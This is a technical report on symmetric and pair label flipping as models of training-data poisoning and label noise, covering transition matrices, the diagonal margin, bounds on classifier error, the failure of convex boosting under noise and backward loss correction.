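# Symmetric and pair label flipping as models of data poisoning

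## Label flipping and the two matrices that describe it

Label flipping corrupts a machine-learning dataset by changing the labels of some training examples and leaving the examples themselves unchanged. For instance, a photograph of a cat might be relabeled as a dog. The person responsible may be an attacker or a careless annotator. Researchers mostly describe both cases with a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example of each true class receives each possible label. Most experiments use one of two such matrices, symmetric flipping or pair flipping.

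Label flipping affects classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as an image or an email, to one of K classes. A neural network classifier computes a probability for each class, with the probabilities summing to 1, and predicts the class with the largest. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. If p is 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and if p is 0.01 the loss is 4.6. The loss is computed from the recorded label even when that label is wrong. If the network gives a cat mislabelled as "dog" a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", the loss is therefore 4.6, and the next training step moves the network toward predicting "dog".

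The true class of a training example is its clean label, and the label it has in the training set, which may be wrong, is its noisy label. Experimenters normally start from a dataset with reliable labels and corrupt only the training labels. Test accuracy, the share of test examples that the trained network classifies correctly, then still measures agreement with the true labels. Three image datasets recur in this work. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small colour training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes.

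### Poisoning, aimed and unaimed

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of malicious samples into a model's training data to manipulate its behaviour. The survey treats changing labels while leaving the inputs untouched as one of the main forms. Attackers can do this because few organisations write their own training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points to datasets built from anonymous and unverified web sources, and to federated learning, in which many users' devices jointly train one model and each user has complete control over the data and labels on their own device.

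An untargeted attack lowers a system's overall accuracy until it is of little use. A targeted attack causes one chosen error and leaves the system's other behaviour intact, so most users notice nothing. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack that changes how a speech recognition system transcribes a particular person saying a particular digit. Label flipping can serve either purpose. Relabelling random examples at random is untargeted, whereas relabelling only spam, and always as legitimate mail, is targeted. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping a small fraction of the spam labels in this targeted way made a spam filter markedly worse.

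### The transition matrix

Each attack can be described by a square matrix T with one row and one column per class. The entry in row i, column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Each row sums to 1 because every example has a label. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of keeping the right label. For a clean dataset, T has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the spam attack changes only the spam row.

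Using a single table of this kind means assuming that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class. Noise that fits this assumption is called class-conditional. Under it, a blurred image of a cat is as likely to be labeled "dog" as a sharp one, which is rarely true of human mistakes. Noise that also varies with the individual example is called instance-dependent. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call the class-conditional assumption an approximation and defend it for sets of very similar classes, such as dog breeds or narrow categories of clothing, which a non-expert may be unable to tell apart in any picture.

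Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that an example's label changes. Symmetric flipping divides ε evenly among the K−1 wrong classes. With five classes the matrix is:

| True class | label 1 | label 2 | label 3 | label 4 | label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1−ε | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| 2 | ε/4 | 1−ε | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| 3 | ε/4 | ε/4 | 1−ε | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| 4 | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 | 1−ε | ε/4 |
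| 5 | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 | ε/4 | 1−ε |

Pair flipping sends all the flipped labels of a class to the next class in the numbering, and those of the last class back to the first:

| True class | label 1 | label 2 | label 3 | label 4 | label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1−ε | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1−ε | ε | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1−ε | ε | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1−ε | ε |
| 5 | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1−ε |

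Suppose the classes are cat, dog, fox, lynx and wolf, in that order, with 1,000 images of each, and the flip rate is 40%. Under symmetric flipping, about 600 of the cats keep the label "cat", and about 100 go to each of the other four labels. Under pair flipping, about 600 again stay "cat", and the other 400 all become "dog". In both cases, the 1,000 images now labelled "dog" include about 600 dogs. The rest are about 100 each of cats, foxes, lynxes and wolves under symmetric flipping, but are all cats under pair flipping. Both types of flipping make the same proportion of labels wrong and leave the size of each labelled class unchanged, so counting labels would not reveal either one. However, the wrong labels agree with one another more strongly under pair flipping.

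### The diagonal margin

The diagonal margin measures that difference. It is the probability of keeping the right label minus the probability of the most likely wrong label. For symmetric flipping it equals 1−ε−ε/(K−1), which simplifies to 1−εK/(K−1). For pair flipping it is 1−2ε. In the five-animal example, the margin is 0.5 for symmetric flipping and 0.2 for pair flipping.

With ten classes, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, symmetric flipping at 50% leaves a margin of 0.44 and pair flipping at 45% leaves 0.10. These two settings became standard hard tests after Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used them in *Co-teaching*, a paper on training two networks that pick out clean examples for each other. *Co-teaching* illustrates the gap with five classes, where the same settings give 0.375 and 0.10, and concludes that pair flipping is much harder. This comparison understates the contrast because the symmetric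 rate is higher. At 45% with ten classes, symmetric flipping would leave a margin of 0.50. Pair flipping needs a rate of only 28% to reduce the margin to 0.44, as symmetric flipping does at 50%.

As long as the margin is positive, the right label is still the most common one among images that unmistakably belong to a class. The margin reaches zero at ε = (K−1)/K for symmetric flipping and at ε = 1/2 for pair flipping. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the same values as the limits for the two kinds of noise. The limit for symmetric flipping is 90% with ten classes and 99% with 100 classes, while the limit for pair flipping is 50% in both cases. Past the limit for pair flipping, most cats are labeled as dogs and most dogs as foxes, and a learner that fits the labels well will make the same errors. Han and colleagues note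 that nobody can learn the true classes from such data without additional assumptions.

Labels can hold information about the true class that the margin does not measure. At the symmetric limit, every label is equally likely for every class, so the labels hold no information. At the pair limit, with three or more classes, they still hold a good deal, since an image labeled "dog" must be a dog or a cat. With ten equally common classes, a clean label carries 3.3 bits of information about the class. Pair flipping at 45% leaves 2.3 bits, while symmetric flipping at 50% leaves only 0.7. Pair flipping is harder for a learner that goes by the most common label, but it leaves more information for someone who knows the matrix.

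With two classes, symmetric and pair flipping are the same. There is only one wrong class, so both matrices have 1−ε on the diagonal and ε off it, and both margins are 1−2ε. Results on two-class problems therefore cannot distinguish the models.

### How an attacker becomes a matrix

Suppose an attacker controls a share α of the training examples, a random share with respect to both class and content, and relabels them by a matrix A, whose entry in row i, column j is the probability that the attacker gives an example of class i the label j. An example of class i escapes the attacker with probability 1−α and keeps its label. Otherwise it receives label j with probability A_ij. Adding the two cases gives the matrix of the whole dataset:

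T = (1−α)I + αA

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The attacker's rule for relabelling decides which model of noise results. For a ten-class dataset with classes of equal size and an attacker who controls 30% of it:

| Attacker's rule | Share of labels that end up wrong | Diagonal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always the next class (pair flipping) | 30% | 0.40 |
| A random other class (symmetric flipping) | 30% | 0.67 |
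| A random class, the true one included | 27% | 0.70 |
| Always the same class, say class 1 | 27% | 0.40 for classes 2 to 10, 1 for class 1 |

No rule can reduce the margin of any class below 1−2α. An attacker reaches this bound by giving every example of a class in their share the same wrong label, which pair flipping does for all classes at once. By this measure, pair flipping is the worst case among attacks that ignore the individual example, and symmetric flipping is close to the mildest among those that leave no label in the share correct. If the labels in the share are purely random, as in the third row, the margin is 1−α, which is zero only when the attacker controls the whole dataset. The third row also describes an annotator who picks labels at random.

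The formula assumes that the attacker controls the same fraction α of every class and chooses examples without regard to their content. If the fraction varies by class, T still exists, but its rows have different flip rates. If the attacker chooses examples by content, such as the cats that look most like dogs, the average flip rates still form a matrix, but the matrix doesn't record which examples were chosen, and that choice may cause much of the damage. Under the formula, a test at 45% pair flipping corresponds to an attacker who has relabelled 45% of the training set. An attacker who controls 1% of it can lower the margin only to 0.98. The usual benchmarks are therefore closer to a badly labelled dataset, or to a hostile labelling contractor, than to a stranger who slips a few bad records into a large collection.

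### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers do not all define "40% symmetric noise" the same way. Han and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues all exclude the true class when they flip a label. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead shuffles the labels of a fraction ε of the training data among themselves, so an example can keep its original class. With ten equally sized classes, about a tenth of the shuffled labels stay the same, so at a reported noise rate of 40%, only about 36% of labels are wrong. With two classes, about 20% would be wrong, and with 100 classes the difference is negligible.

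The orientation of the matrix is a second source of error. Patrini and colleagues and Han and colleagues put the true class in the rows, and so does *SIGUA* (2018), a later paper on learning with noisy labels that uses the same two matrices under other symbols. This is only a convention. If the true class is in the columns, the columns sum to 1, and every formula that uses T needs its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The symmetric matrix is its own transpose, so a mix-up there is harmless and can go unnoticed. The transpose of the pair matrix flips each class to the previous one instead of the next, so code with the mix-up can pass every test on symmetric noise and still correct for the wrong flips on pair noise.

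"Asymmetric" is the least settled of these terms. Patrini and colleagues apply it to class-conditional noise in general, whereas He and colleagues reserve it for flips between classes that look alike and list pair flipping separately. This report roughly follows Patrini and colleagues, using the word for any class-conditional noise whose matrix is not the symmetric one, including pair flipping. The stated rate can also mislead, because it may apply only to the affected classes. In Patrini and colleagues' version for CIFAR-10, trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs are swapped, while the other five classes stay clean. A rate of 60% therefore means that 60% of the labels in the affected classes are flipped, which is 30% of the dataset.

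### Where the two models came from

Symmetric and pair flipping both derive from a two-class model in learning theory. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which gave the wrong result. In their model, each traveller's label is reversed independently with probability η < 1/2. At η = 1/2 the labels would be random, and nothing could be learned from them.

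The diagonal margin already appears in their proof. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the noisy reports at a rate of η + d(1−2η), while the correct rule disagrees at rate η. The gap, d(1−2η), is the error d times the two-class margin 1−2η. At η = 0.4, a rule that errs on one traveller in ten disagrees with 42% of the reports and the correct rule with 40%. With enough examples, the official can detect this two-point gap and so choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. The number of examples needed grows as η approaches 1/2.

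Angluin and Laird distinguished their random errors from the malicious errors that Leslie Valiant had studied in 1985, where an adversary chooses both the example and its label in the worst possible way. Learners can tolerate only a low rate of malicious errors. The milder random-error model spread, and in 1998 Kearns described it in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* as a common paradigm in experimental machine learning.

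Pair flipping came from a different concern, that people confuse particular classes with one another. Patrini and colleagues built matrices to mimic such mistakes. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale form one), and they flipped each class to the next within its group, in a circle. Han and colleagues extended the circle to the whole list of classes and presented it as a simulation of labellers who err only between very similar classes. This is a loose imitation. Like human mistakes, the flips are concentrated on a single wrong class, but that class need not resemble the true one. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so cats become deer and frogs become horses, and on MNIST a 9 becomes a 0.

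Security researchers adopted the random model directly. The survey by Zhao and colleagues defines label flipping as a random choice among the other classes, which is symmetric flipping if the attacker's examples are a random sample. *PACOL* (2023), a study of attacks on models that learn a series of tasks, uses random flips as one of its attacks and finds them already strong. Pair flipping comes from the literature on labelling mistakes, and the attacker's formula above relates its results to poisoning. Other work gives the attacker more freedom. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), which deals only with two classes, defines the attack as a search for the set of examples whose flipped labels do the most damage. That definition includes the adversary that Angluin and Laird left out in 1988, and no transition matrix describes how the adversary chooses the examples.

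## Theory: when flipped labels change the best possible classifier

A classifier that picks the most probable class for every input has the lowest possible error. That error is rarely zero, because some inputs are ambiguous. If 70% of the photographs that look like a certain blurred one show cats and 30% show dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. Flipping labels changes how often each label occurs at each input. With unlimited data, a learner can estimate these frequencies exactly, but the most common label at an input may not be the most probable true class. Where the two differ, collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

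The transition matrix links the two sets of probabilities. Let p_i be the clean probability of class i at some input, and q_j the probability that an example there carries the label j. Since an example of class i carries the label j with probability T_ij, adding over the classes gives

q_j = p_1·T_1j + p_2·T_2j + … + p_K·T_Kj

or q = Tᵀp in matrix form. The sum runs down a column of T, which is why the transpose Tᵀ appears. Take the blurred photograph, the five animals in the order cat, dog, fox, lynx, wolf, and a flip rate of 45%. Under symmetric flipping, "cat" makes up about 42% of the labels on such photographs, "dog" 24% and each of the others 11%. Under pair flipping the figures are 38.5% for "cat", 48% for "dog" and 13.5% for "fox". "Dog" has overtaken "cat", although a cat is still more than twice as probable.

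### Symmetric flips keep the order of the classes

For the symmetric matrix, the sum becomes

q_j = (1−ε)p_j + (1−p_j)·ε/(K−1) = ε/(K−1) + m·p_j, where m = 1 − εK/(K−1)

Symmetric flipping multiplies every class probability by the diagonal margin m and then adds the same constant to each. This shrinks the gaps between classes but keeps their order the same at every input, as long as m is positive, which means ε is below (K−1)/K. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that if a learner's estimates of the noisy class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, its error converges to the best possible error. The learner doesn't need to know ε, because the most common label at each input is already the best prediction.

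The formula also predicts an abrupt failure when ε exceeds (K−1)/K, because the factor m becomes negative and the order reverses. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues tested this in *Label Noise* (2024) with ten classes, where the limit is 90%. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 they fitted a linear classifier to image features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels.

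| Symmetric flip rate | Test accuracy, MNIST | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 84.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

At 95% both classifiers do far worse than random guessing, which would score 10%, because the true class has become the least common label. The decline between 50% and 85% comes from having a fixed number of examples while the gaps between classes shrink. The formula doesn't predict this decline because it assumes unlimited data.

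### Pair flips move the boundary

Pair flipping gives each label a share of the class before it, so q_j = (1−ε)p_j + ε·p_(j−1). Suppose there are at least three classes, and an input belongs to class i with probability p and to class i+1 with probability 1−p. Three labels can occur there:

- label i, with probability (1−ε)p
- label i+1, with probability (1−ε)(1−p) + εp
- label i+2, with probability ε(1−p)

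Label i is the most common only if (1−ε)p is larger than (1−ε)(1−p) + εp. Solving for p gives

p > (1−ε)/(2−3ε)

The threshold would be one half without flips. An input whose probability of class i is between one half and the new threshold most likely belongs to class i, but its most common label after flipping is i+1.

| Pair flip rate | Probability that class i must exceed | Odds of class i against class i+1 |
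|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.33 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 1.75 to 1 |
| 45% | 0.85 | 5.5 to 1 |

The threshold odds are (1−ε)/(1−2ε), where 1−2ε is the diagonal margin, so they grow without limit as the flip rate ε nears 50%. An input whose top class exceeds the threshold keeps its best guess, however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

Pair flipping always moves the boundary between two classes toward the one whose examples are mislabeled as the other. Some cats are labeled "dog" but no dogs are labeled "cat", so on a series of pictures that runs gradually from clear cats to clear dogs, the learned boundary lies too far toward the cats. The boundary between dogs and foxes likewise moves toward the dogs, and the boundary between the last class and the first moves toward the last. With two classes, labels flip in both directions at equal rates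 and the effects cancel, so the calculation needs a third class.

How much this raises the error depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) splits inputs into those where the clean and noisy best guesses agree and those where they differ, and notes that the second group consists mostly of inputs near a class boundary. Under pair flipping, moving a guess from class i to class i+1 raises the error at that input from 1−p to p. The ratio of the two is (1−ε)/(1−2ε) at the threshold, so with unlimited data, a learner that ignores pair flips has at most that many times the best possible error. If the best possible error is 1%, the limit is 1.33% at a flip rate of 20% and 5.5% at 45%.

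Gábor Lugosi reached a similar bound in 1992 for two classes with unequal flip rates a and b, both below one half. As Priebe and colleagues restate it, the best error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2|a−b|/(1−2·max(a,b)). The error could at most triple with rates of 20% and 40%, and it would not increase with equal rates, which fits the symmetric case.

When no input is ambiguous, the ceiling is zero. Zhu and colleagues proved that if every input belongs to one class with certainty, flipping leaves the best guess unchanged exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of T. Pair flipping meets that condition at any rate below 50%. This probably explains why Priebe and colleagues found the 50% limit achievable when they trained convolutional networks on pair-flipped MNIST and CIFAR-10, since people can identify most of those images without much doubt.

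If inputs may be ambiguous, the requirement is much stricter. Zhu and colleagues proved that only symmetric flipping meets it for every set of class probabilities. Their proof uses inputs where classes are tied, because harmless flips must preserve ties. If all K classes are equally probable, each label occurs in proportion to its column sum, so every column of T must sum to 1. If class k has probability zero and the others are equally probable, label j occurs with probability (1−T_kj)/(K−1), so all the off-diagonal entries in row k must be equal. Each row could then have its own flip rate, but because the columns sum to 1, each rate must equal the average of the others, so all the rates are the same. Pair flipping meets the column condition but not the row condition. The flip rate may differ between inputs, as long as the flips at each input are symmetric.

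### Relative signal strength

The order of the classes determines what a learner reaches with unlimited data. With limited data, the size of the gaps matters too, since a learner can mistake the order of two labels that are almost equally common. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the relative signal strength of an input. For each class j other than the best guess, take the gap between the top noisy probability and q_j, and divide it by the gap between the top clean probability and p_j. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios:

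min over j of (max q − q_j) / (max p − p_j)

If the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the strength is the smallest ratio, (0.6−0.3)/(1−0) = 0.3. If the most likely class under the noisy labels is not the most likely under the clean labels, the strength is 0, because the ratio for that class has a zero numerator and a nonzero denominator.

Symmetric flipping shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the relative signal strength equals the diagonal margin at every input. Under pair flipping, it equals the diagonal margin, 1−2ε, only where the class is certain. At a flip rate of 45%, a picture that is certainly a cat has a strength of 0.10. A picture that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1 has a strength of 0.04, and one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has none. Pictures more likely to be dogs than cats keep a strength of at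 least 0.10.

Two bounds follow, both on the excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error on clean labels exceeds the best possible. Fix a strength κ, and let β be the largest share of inputs that may have a strength of κ or less. (Zhu and colleagues write ε for this share, but it is not a flip rate.) For any learning method whatsoever, some problem that fits these limits leaves an expected excess error of at least

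β·(K−1)/K + c/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training examples and c a constant. The first term comes from inputs that the labels tell the learner nothing about. In the proof, one point holds a share β of all inputs and carries the same label whatever its true class, so the learner can only guess among K classes. The second term is the usual cost of a finite sample, enlarged because a noisy gap of a given size stands for a clean gap 1/κ times as large.

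The upper bound concerns the simplest learner, one that ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Apart from constants and logarithms, its expected excess error is at most

β + (1/κ)·√(V/n)

where V, the Natarajan dimension, measures how flexible the family of available classifiers is. The family must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. The proof treats the two kinds of input separately. Weak inputs can contribute no more than their share β, and at strong inputs each unit of excess error on noisy labels costs at most 1/κ units on clean ones.

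Since the two bounds nearly match, Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. They estimate that β is at most 4% for one set of human CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of which are wrong.

The conclusion covers only the worst problem within the limits, where the labels of weak inputs carry no information, and a learner that knows nothing about T. Under pair flipping, the labels of weak inputs can still be informative. The blurred photograph has zero signal strength at a 45% flip rate, but its labels occur in proportions of 38.5%, 48% and 13.5%, and someone who knows T can use them to recover the original 70% cat and 30% dog. The lower bound doesn't rule out such corrections, because it applies only to learners that don't know T.

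Under pair flipping, κ is also hard to choose, because the strength falls gradually to zero as inputs approach the shifted boundary. Zhu and colleagues give a further bound for this case. If the share of inputs with a strength between 0 and κ is at most proportional to κ, the part of the excess error that more data can remove shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four times. The rest of the excess error is exactly the share of inputs whose best guess the flips have changed.

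### The price in data

Under the main bound, an error that scales with 1/(κ√n) stays the same if n grows by 1/κ². Clean labels have κ = 1, so 1/κ² is roughly how many times more examples the noise-ignorant learner needs to match its performance on clean data. For ten classes and unambiguous inputs:

| Flips | κ | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 0.78 | 1.7 times |
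| Pair, 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| Symmetric, 50% | 0.44 | 5 times |
| Symmetric, 80% | 0.11 | 81 times |
| Pair, 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |

By this estimate, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are equivalent to about 10,000 clean ones under 50% symmetric flipping and only 500 under 45% pair flipping. The bounds determine how the number of examples needed grows, but not the constants, so these figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The hundredfold reduction under pair flipping also applies only to a learner that relies on the most common label, not to one that knows the matrix of flip probabilities.

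The two-class theory has the same exponent. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out Angluin and Laird's guarantee for choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. To get the error below e with probability 1−δ from a list of N rules, one of which is perfect, it is enough to have

2·ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1−2ε)²)

examples, where 1−2ε is the two-class diagonal margin. With 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,100 examples when flips are very rare, 53,000 at a flip rate of 40% and 212,000 at 45%. Diochnos adds that Philip Laird later found a tighter bound, in which the count grows with 1/e instead of 1/e².

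### Convex losses and limited models

These guarantees concern learners that minimise the number of mistakes, or that eventually estimate the class probabilities correctly. Minimising mistakes directly is often impractical. Diochnos shows that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so no fast method is known or expected, even for rules as simple as "all of these features are present". Practitioners instead minimise a convex loss, a bowl-shaped penalty that an algorithm can descend without getting stuck.

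Boosting combines many weak rules in a weighted vote, and popular versions such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost choose the weights by minimising a convex loss in place of the error count. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) proved that for any such loss and any symmetric flip rate between 0 and 50% in a two-class problem, there is a tiny dataset that boosting classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on flipped ones.

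The dataset has four positive examples, one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The rule "positive if the first coordinate is positive" is right on all four. The learner computes a score a·x₁ + b·x₂ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Without flips, it can make a arbitrarily large, and all four scores become positive. With flips, some copies of the example at (1, 0) are labeled negative, and a large a makes the loss on those copies very high, so a settles at a moderate value. Since γ is small, a then adds almost nothing to the scores of the other three examples, and their signs depend mainly on b. The example at (γ, 5γ) pulls b upward five times as hard as each example at (γ, −γ) pulls it downward, so b becomes positive and the two examples at (γ, −γ) get negative scores.

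For instance, with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), 10% flips and γ = 0.01, the fitted model gives those two examples a 0.46 probability of being positive, although 90% of their labels are positive. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights in advance prevents the failure. Long and Servedio also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 larger datasets of a similar design, with 10% of the labels flipped. The average training errors were 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

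This does not contradict the result on ranking. "Positive" remains the more common label at all four examples, and the learner can still choose the rule that classifies them all correctly. Minimizing the number of mistakes would select that rule. The logistic loss, however, is lowest when the model matches the noisy probabilities, which means predicting 0.9 for every example, and no weighted sum of these two coordinates can produce the same score at all the points. Minimizing the loss therefore means accepting a worse fit at some examples to get a better fit at others, which can leave some examples with negative scores and so misclassify them. Long and Servedio explain in essentially this way why their theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that boosting converges to the best classifier. Those proofs assume a set of rules rich enough to fit the data as well as any function could.

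Many later papers attributed the failure to the convex loss or the boosting procedure. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) tested this explanation by keeping both and changing the model. Their boosting algorithm fails on the Long and Servedio data when it builds a linear vote. It learns the best classifier at any flip rate below 50% when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same kind of loss. They analyse only training on the complete set of possible inputs, so their result does not cover how these richer models perform on new examples. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) gives a guarantee for new examples with a different booster. Its error bound depends on how unevenly flips fall across the examples, and uniform symmetric flips do not affect the bound once the training set is large enough.

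### Conditions behind the guarantees

In principle, deep networks are flexible enough to avoid the failure Long and Servedio described. Priebe and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, some of them reach the best possible error under symmetric flipping at any rate below (K−1)/K. The proof requires L1 consistency, which means that as the data grow, the average absolute difference between the network's estimates and the true noisy class probabilities goes to zero. Earlier work had proved consistency for networks with fewer parameters than training examples. For networks with more parameters than examples, which include most modern ones, the proof of consistency is a 2022 result that holds for particular choices of starting weights, step size and number of training steps. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their experiments, so the robustness they observed is encouraging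 but doesn't test the theorem's main assumption.

Real networks are trained on finite data and often have enough parameters to fit every label, including the wrong ones. V is then at least as large as n, and the upper bound for the noise-ignorant learner is vacuous. Feng and colleagues argue that this is why guarantees for unlimited data stop holding once a network memorises its noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training a large network directly on noisy labels often leads to overfitting. They recommend ignoring the noise only when fitting a simple classifier to features that another model learned without the labels.

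All of these results also assume that the mislabeled examples are chosen at random, but a weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan about a two-class problem in which an adversary has probability ε of being allowed to flip each label, and may choose not to. The learner needs no more examples than it would if the flips were purely random, because each time the adversary declines, the correct rule disagrees with one fewer label, and no bad rule's disagreements can fall by more than one.

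An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than random flipping. Diochnos gives a case in which the class depends only on how many of an input's binary features equal 1, so the learner in effect takes the majority label in each group of inputs with the same count. The adversary picks groups that together hold slightly more than a share e of all inputs and flips just over half of the labels in each, which is little more than e/2 of all labels. Every rule that minimises disagreements with the training labels is then wrong on all of those groups. An attacker who controls just over 5% of a large enough training set can therefore force an error of 10%, even though random flips at 40% would do no lasting damage on the same problem. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker has reduced the signal strength to zero on a tenth of the inputs and left it unchanged everywhere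 else.

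## Theory: correcting the loss when the matrix is known

Under pair flipping, a learner that fits the noisy labels directly learns the wrong class boundaries, and more data doesn't correct them. If the matrix T is known, building it into the training loss can avoid this. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, so that the flips cancel on average. Forward correction passes the network's predictions through T and compares the result with the noisy labels. The derivations below assume the true T is known, since estimating it from the flipped data is a separate problem.

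### Backward correction

The two-class version is the easiest to follow. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a loss that can be computed from noisy labels but whose average over the flips equals the loss on the clean label. Suppose 30% of spam messages carry the label "legitimate" and 10% of legitimate messages carry the label "spam". For one message and one set of predictions, let S be the ordinary loss for the label "spam" and L the ordinary loss for "legitimate", and let S′ and L′ be the corrected losses. The averages come out right if

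0.7·S′ + 0.3·L′ = S (when the message is really spam)

0.1·S′ + 0.9·L′ = L (when it is really legitimate)

Solving the two equations gives S′ = 1.5·S − 0.5·L and L′ = 1.17·L − 0.17·S. With general flip rates a for spam and b for legitimate mail, the first becomes

S′ = [(1−b)·S − a·L] / (1−a−b)

and L′ follows by swapping the roles. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is the diagonal margin 1−2ε.

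Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes. Let ℓ be the list of ordinary losses, one for each label an example might carry, and ℓ′ the list of corrected ones. An example of true class i carries the label j with probability T_ij, so its average corrected loss is the sum of T_ij·ℓ′_j over j. This has to equal ℓ_i for every class i, which in matrix form is Tℓ′ = ℓ. Hence

ℓ′ = T⁻¹ℓ

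and the proof is a single substitution: averaging over the flips gives Tℓ′ = TT⁻¹ℓ = ℓ. The identity holds at every input and for any predictions. With unlimited data, every network therefore has the same average corrected loss on noisy labels as it has ordinary loss on clean ones, and the best network in any family stays the best, even if the family is very limited.

Correcting the loss fixes the failure that Long and Servedio constructed for convex losses. On their four-example dataset with 10% of labels flipped, minimising the ordinary logistic loss gives a rule that misclassifies two examples. The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the clean logistic loss. That loss approaches zero only if all four scores become large and positive, so minimising it leads to a rule that classifies all four examples correctly.

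The corrected loss is also still convex in this case, despite its minus sign. For a score t, the logistic loss is log(1+e^(−t)) for a positive label and log(1+e^t) for a negative one. These differ by exactly t, so the correction only adds a straight line to the ordinary loss and leaves its curvature unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues show that the same is true of the squared loss and the Huber loss. It is not true of the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and the corrected hinge loss can have several local minima.

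Correcting the loss removes the bias, but learning from flipped labels still takes more data. In the bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the main error term is proportional to the corrected loss's maximum slope with respect to the score. With equal flip rates, this is the original loss's maximum slope divided by 1−2ε. At a flip rate of 45%, it is ten times as large, and offsetting that takes about 100 times the data, roughly the same increase that a learner ignoring the flips needs.

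### The two inverses for ten classes

The symmetric matrix has a simple inverse. Each row has the same weight on the recorded label and another, negative weight on every other label. At a flip rate of 50% with ten classes, the row for class 1 is

2.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125

The corrected loss for an image labelled "class 1" is 2.125 times the ordinary loss for class 1, minus an eighth of the loss for each of the other classes.

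For pair flipping at 45%, the row for class 1 is

2.10, −1.72, 1.41, −1.15, 0.94, −0.77, 0.63, −0.52, 0.42, −0.35

and each later row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. Each weight is the one before it times −ε/(1−ε), here −0.82. The alternating signs come from a chain of cancellations. Let class 1 be cats, class 2 dogs and class 3 foxes. A cat carries the label "dog" 45% of the time, and each such label adds 2.10 times the dog loss. The other 55% of cats, labelled "cat", have to cancel this, so the label "cat" gets a weight of −1.72 on the dog loss (0.55 × 1.72 = 0.45 × 2.10). The label "dog" has its own weight of −1.72 on the fox loss, so the label "cat" needs +1.41 there, and so on round the circle.

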